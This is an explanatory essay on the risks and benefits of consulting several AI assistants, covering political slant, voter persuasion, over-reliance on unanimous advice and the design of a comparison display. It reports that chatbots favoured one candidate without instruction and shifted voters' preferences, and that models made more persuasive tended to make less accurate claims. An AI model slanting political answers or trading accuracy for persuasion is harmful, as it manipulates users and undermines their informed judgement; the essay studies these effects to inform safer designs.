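A reader who never checks their assistant's answers is exposed to whatever slant it has. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) tested the effect before the 2024 US presidential election, when Joe Biden was still the expected Democratic candidate. They had 695 registered voters discuss the candidates' policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo, while 240 others wrote down their own thoughts. Nobody told the models to persuade, but all three favoured Biden.

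Each voter divided 100 points between Biden and Donald Trump. After the voters had five exchanges with a model, Biden's average rose from 50.8 to 52.4, and his lead in the simulated vote grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. Voters who started out neutral moved most, to 54.2.

Llama 3 favoured Biden most strongly, yet it moved Trump supporters by only 0.8 points, compared with 3.3 for GPT-4, which favoured him least. Some Trump supporters hardened their views in response to an obvious slant. A mild slant may therefore change opinions more, and it gives readers less reason to look for a second answer. The experiment used only one set of instructions, and Potter and colleagues warn that the effect may have faded.

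*Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) gave Democrats and Republicans a deliberately liberal, conservative or neutral model to help them form opinions on obscure political topics and divide a budget. According to Potter and colleagues' summary, the slanted models moved people's decisions in the direction of the slant.

Larger experiments followed in 2025. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Hause Lin and colleagues told models to argue for a candidate. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and in Canada and Poland the effects on opposition voters were around 10 points. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people in Britain. The methods that made models more persuasive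 also tended to make their claims less accurate.

These two teams instructed the models to persuade, so their results show what an assistant could do if its maker wanted to win votes, not what it does by default. A second assistant could expose some of the false claims if it doesn't make the same ones.

### Two assistants with opposite slants

The experiment closest to this situation is in *Biased AI improves human decision-making but reduces trust* (2025), by Shiyang Lai and colleagues. About 2,500 people evaluated information with help from versions of GPT-4o that had different political leanings. People with a partisan assistant performed better, engaged more and judged the information with less bias than people with a neutral one. The benefit was larger when the assistant opposed their views.

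People didn't recognise this benefit. They gave the partisan assistants too little credit and the neutral ones too much. When Lai and colleagues gave them two assistants with biases on either side of their own position, there was no longer a gap between how useful the help seemed and how useful it was.

This is good evidence for comparing assistants with opposing views, at least on tasks where researchers can score performance. But Lai and colleagues designed their assistants to lean in opposite directions. Most commercial assistants lean the same way on American domestic politics, so a user who picks two well-known brands may not get that contrast.

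Studies of news and social media have found more mixed effects from contact with opposing views. Christopher Bail and colleagues (2018) paid American Twitter users to spend a month following an account that reposted messages from the other political side. Republicans became more conservative, and Democrats became slightly more liberal, though the change among Democrats was too small to rule out chance. In 2020, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN for a month. The viewers became more moderate on some subjects, but most of the change faded once they went back to their usual channels.

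The material may explain part of the difference. Bail's participants got short messages from politicians and commentators, many of them written to rally supporters, while the Fox viewers got hours of reporting on events they had heard little about. An assistant's answer is usually more like the reporting, and the reader has asked for it. These are reasons to expect less backlash, but it can still happen, as it did with the Trump supporters who hardened their views after talking to a model.

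### Choosing the assistant that agrees with you

Lai and Bail decided what their participants would see, whereas in ordinary life people choose for themselves. Andrew Hall, one of the researchers behind the American ratings of slant, sees some merit in companies offering assistants with different politics, because no company would then dictate values to everyone. But he also asks, in Harrison's article, whether it is good for people to pick an assistant that shares their values if it tells them only what they already believe.

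Some of Potter and colleagues' participants wanted that choice, and one thought it would be fun to talk to a left- or right-leaning AI. The researchers also calculated what might happen if Biden supporters and neutral voters chose Llama 3 while Trump supporters chose GPT-4. The margin moved from −0.4 to 6.8 points, compared with 0.7 to 4.6 in the whole sample. They picked this combination after seeing the results, so it shows what could happen but is a poor basis for a forecast.

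The evidence that people choose sources by political affinity is stronger for news than for AI assistants. In *Red Media, Blue Media* (2009), Shanto Iyengar and Kyu Hahn put different news organisations' names on the same headlines. Republicans preferred stories that carried the Fox News label, and Democrats avoided them. People probably choose between assistants in a similar way once the brands have political reputations, as Grok already does.

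A reader who sees four answers can still believe the one they like. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) cites earlier research on human advisers in which people preferred to pick among opinions but rarely did better than a simple average. Picking is legitimate on a question of value, since the reader eventually has to take a position, but it does harm when the reader picks before reading the other answers.

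### Treating agreement as proof

Tsuchiya and Baba also ran their own experiment with 348 people. Participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a person on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. They made a first guess, read advice from one, three or five simulated AI advisers, and gave a final answer. Each adviser was right 70% of the time and gave reasons in plain language.

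People were more accurate with three advisers than with one, but five brought no further gain. When the advisers largely agreed, people relied on them too much and adopted their mistakes. A single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform. This is a strong argument for keeping the dissenting answer visible, even if the dissenter is usually wrong, because it reminds the reader that the question is open.

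People also treat repetition as confirmation when all the answers come from one model. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025) tested a display of several responses from the same system. The display had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the system, but some users checked an answer against the others. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants who returned to a question and could exchange several messages with ChatGPT changed their answer in three of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19.

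Readers' confidence in unanimous answers is partly justified, since a unanimous panel is right more often than a divided one. That confidence becomes dangerous when readers assume the assistants reached their answers independently.

Readers may respond differently to agreement on questions of values. Tsuchiya and Baba describe an earlier study of several AI personas discussing social issues, in which people didn't take the personas' agreement as a sign of reliability, and larger groups could provoke resistance. If that holds for commercial assistants, readers are most likely to trust a unanimous panel too much on contested facts, where a shared mistake can mislead them.

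### Giving up when the answers conflict

Disagreement can make people more careful, but it can also make them discard good advice. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) asked people to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative after seeing an AI model's recommendation. Some also saw a second opinion, supposedly from another person or another AI model. In experiments with 428 and 516 people, those who always saw a second opinion accepted fewer wrong recommendations from the AI model, but they also rejected more right ones. Their accuracy didn't change significantly. It made no difference whether the second opinion supposedly came from a person or a machine.

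Suppose assistant A is right about 90 of 100 yes-or-no claims, assistant B is right about 70, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on about 34 claims, with A right on 27 and B right on seven. A reader who switches from A's answer to B's whenever they disagree will correct seven mistakes and make 27 new ones. Disagreement is a reason to look at the evidence, but the reader can't tell from it alone which assistant to doubt.

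*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier experiments that people seem to take visible disagreement as a sign of how far to trust the whole system, rather than as evidence about the case in front of them. In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, wide disagreement confused participants and made them worse at telling good advice from bad.

In a 2011 experiment, Raymond Pingree found that news articles which reported both sides of a factual dispute without resolving it made readers less confident that they could work out the truth in politics, at least if they cared about the issue. Four conflicting answers from AI assistants, with no guidance, might have the same effect, though Pingree tested only news articles.

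Conflicting answers do less harm when a question has no single right answer. In the experiment that showed users several responses from one system, some users welcomed the variety, particularly on subjective matters. A reader who wants to know why people disagree about assisted dying learns something from two opposing answers. But a reader who wants to know whether a drug is safe to take with alcohol mostly learns from them that they need to ask a pharmacist.

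### Time and money

If four assistants each write 400 words, someone reading 240 words a minute needs nearly seven minutes to read all four answers, compared with less than two minutes for one. Comparing the answers takes more time. In Lu and colleagues' first experiment, people who always saw a second opinion took significantly longer to decide, even though that opinion was only a single verdict.

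Cost is a smaller obstacle for occasional questions, because most of the large assistants have free versions. In the Ipsos survey, 48% of users said they had never been asked to upgrade to a paid plan to continue. Someone who wants the strongest models from three companies may need three subscriptions, or one subscription to a tool that queries all three.

Lu and colleagues tried a less demanding arrangement with 336 people, some of whom could ask for a second opinion whenever they wanted one. The option didn't increase decision time. Those who used it accepted fewer of the AI model's wrong recommendations without rejecting more of its right ones, but only when the second opinion usually agreed with the model.

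This arrangement is weak on political questions because people are more likely to doubt an answer they dislike, so those who most need a second opinion may never ask for it. A tool could instead check the other assistants automatically and show a one-line note under the main answer if they disagree, with a link to their full answers.

### What a display should tell the reader

In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), warnings about the risks of AI health information lowered people's trust overall but didn't change how confident they felt about deciding when to rely on it, which was already fairly high. If a warning makes readers doubt right and wrong answers equally, it adds to the under-use that Lu and colleagues found. Details about the particular answers should be more useful than a general warning. In the study of reliance on ChatGPT, participants said they were influenced by explanations,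 sources and inconsistencies, all of which a panel display can show.

For a question such as whether schools should ban phones, the display might contain the following (the findings are invented):

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Disputed fact | A and B expect better exam results; C expects no change |
| Shared sources | A and B both rely on the same trial in one city |
| Disputed value | Whether parents or schools should decide if a child can be reached |
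| Worth of agreement | All three expect less phone use in class; on similar settled questions, 9% of this panel's unanimous answers were wrong |
| Makers | A is from OpenAI, B from Google and C from Alibaba |

Without the line about sources, a reader would count A and B as two votes for better exam results, when they are one piece of evidence because they share a source. A tool can find such overlaps by comparing the links the assistants cite and tracing them back to the original study or news report. It can't do this for what a model learned in training, so it should mark any answer written without a search as having unknown sources.

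Separating facts from values shows readers how to handle a conflict between answers. They can look up the trial, but they have to decide for themselves how much parents' wishes matter. A reliability figure can apply only to the factual question.

Any figure for how much weight the assistants' agreement deserves has to come from tests of the same panel on similar questions, and it needs updating whenever a company replaces its model. Because these tests use settled disputes, the display should include a warning that the figure is probably too optimistic for open ones. If no comparable test exists, the display should give no figure.

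Knowing which company made an assistant helps a reader judge its answer, as when DeepSeek answers a question about Tibet. Naming the underlying model would also show that Truth Search and Perplexity share an answer engine. But Iyengar and Hahn's study of headlines suggests that names can also determine what people read. A reasonable compromise is to call the assistants A, B and C at first and reveal the companies once the reader has opened the answers.

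The existing experiments support parts of this design but don't show that it works as a whole. A company could test it by giving people some panels that agree on a mistake and others in which a lone assistant disagrees with the rest and is either right or wrong. If the display works, people will reject more of the shared mistakes without rejecting more of the right answers. Asking them whether they found it helpful wouldn't be enough, since the people in Lai and colleagues' experiment misjudged which assistants had helped them.
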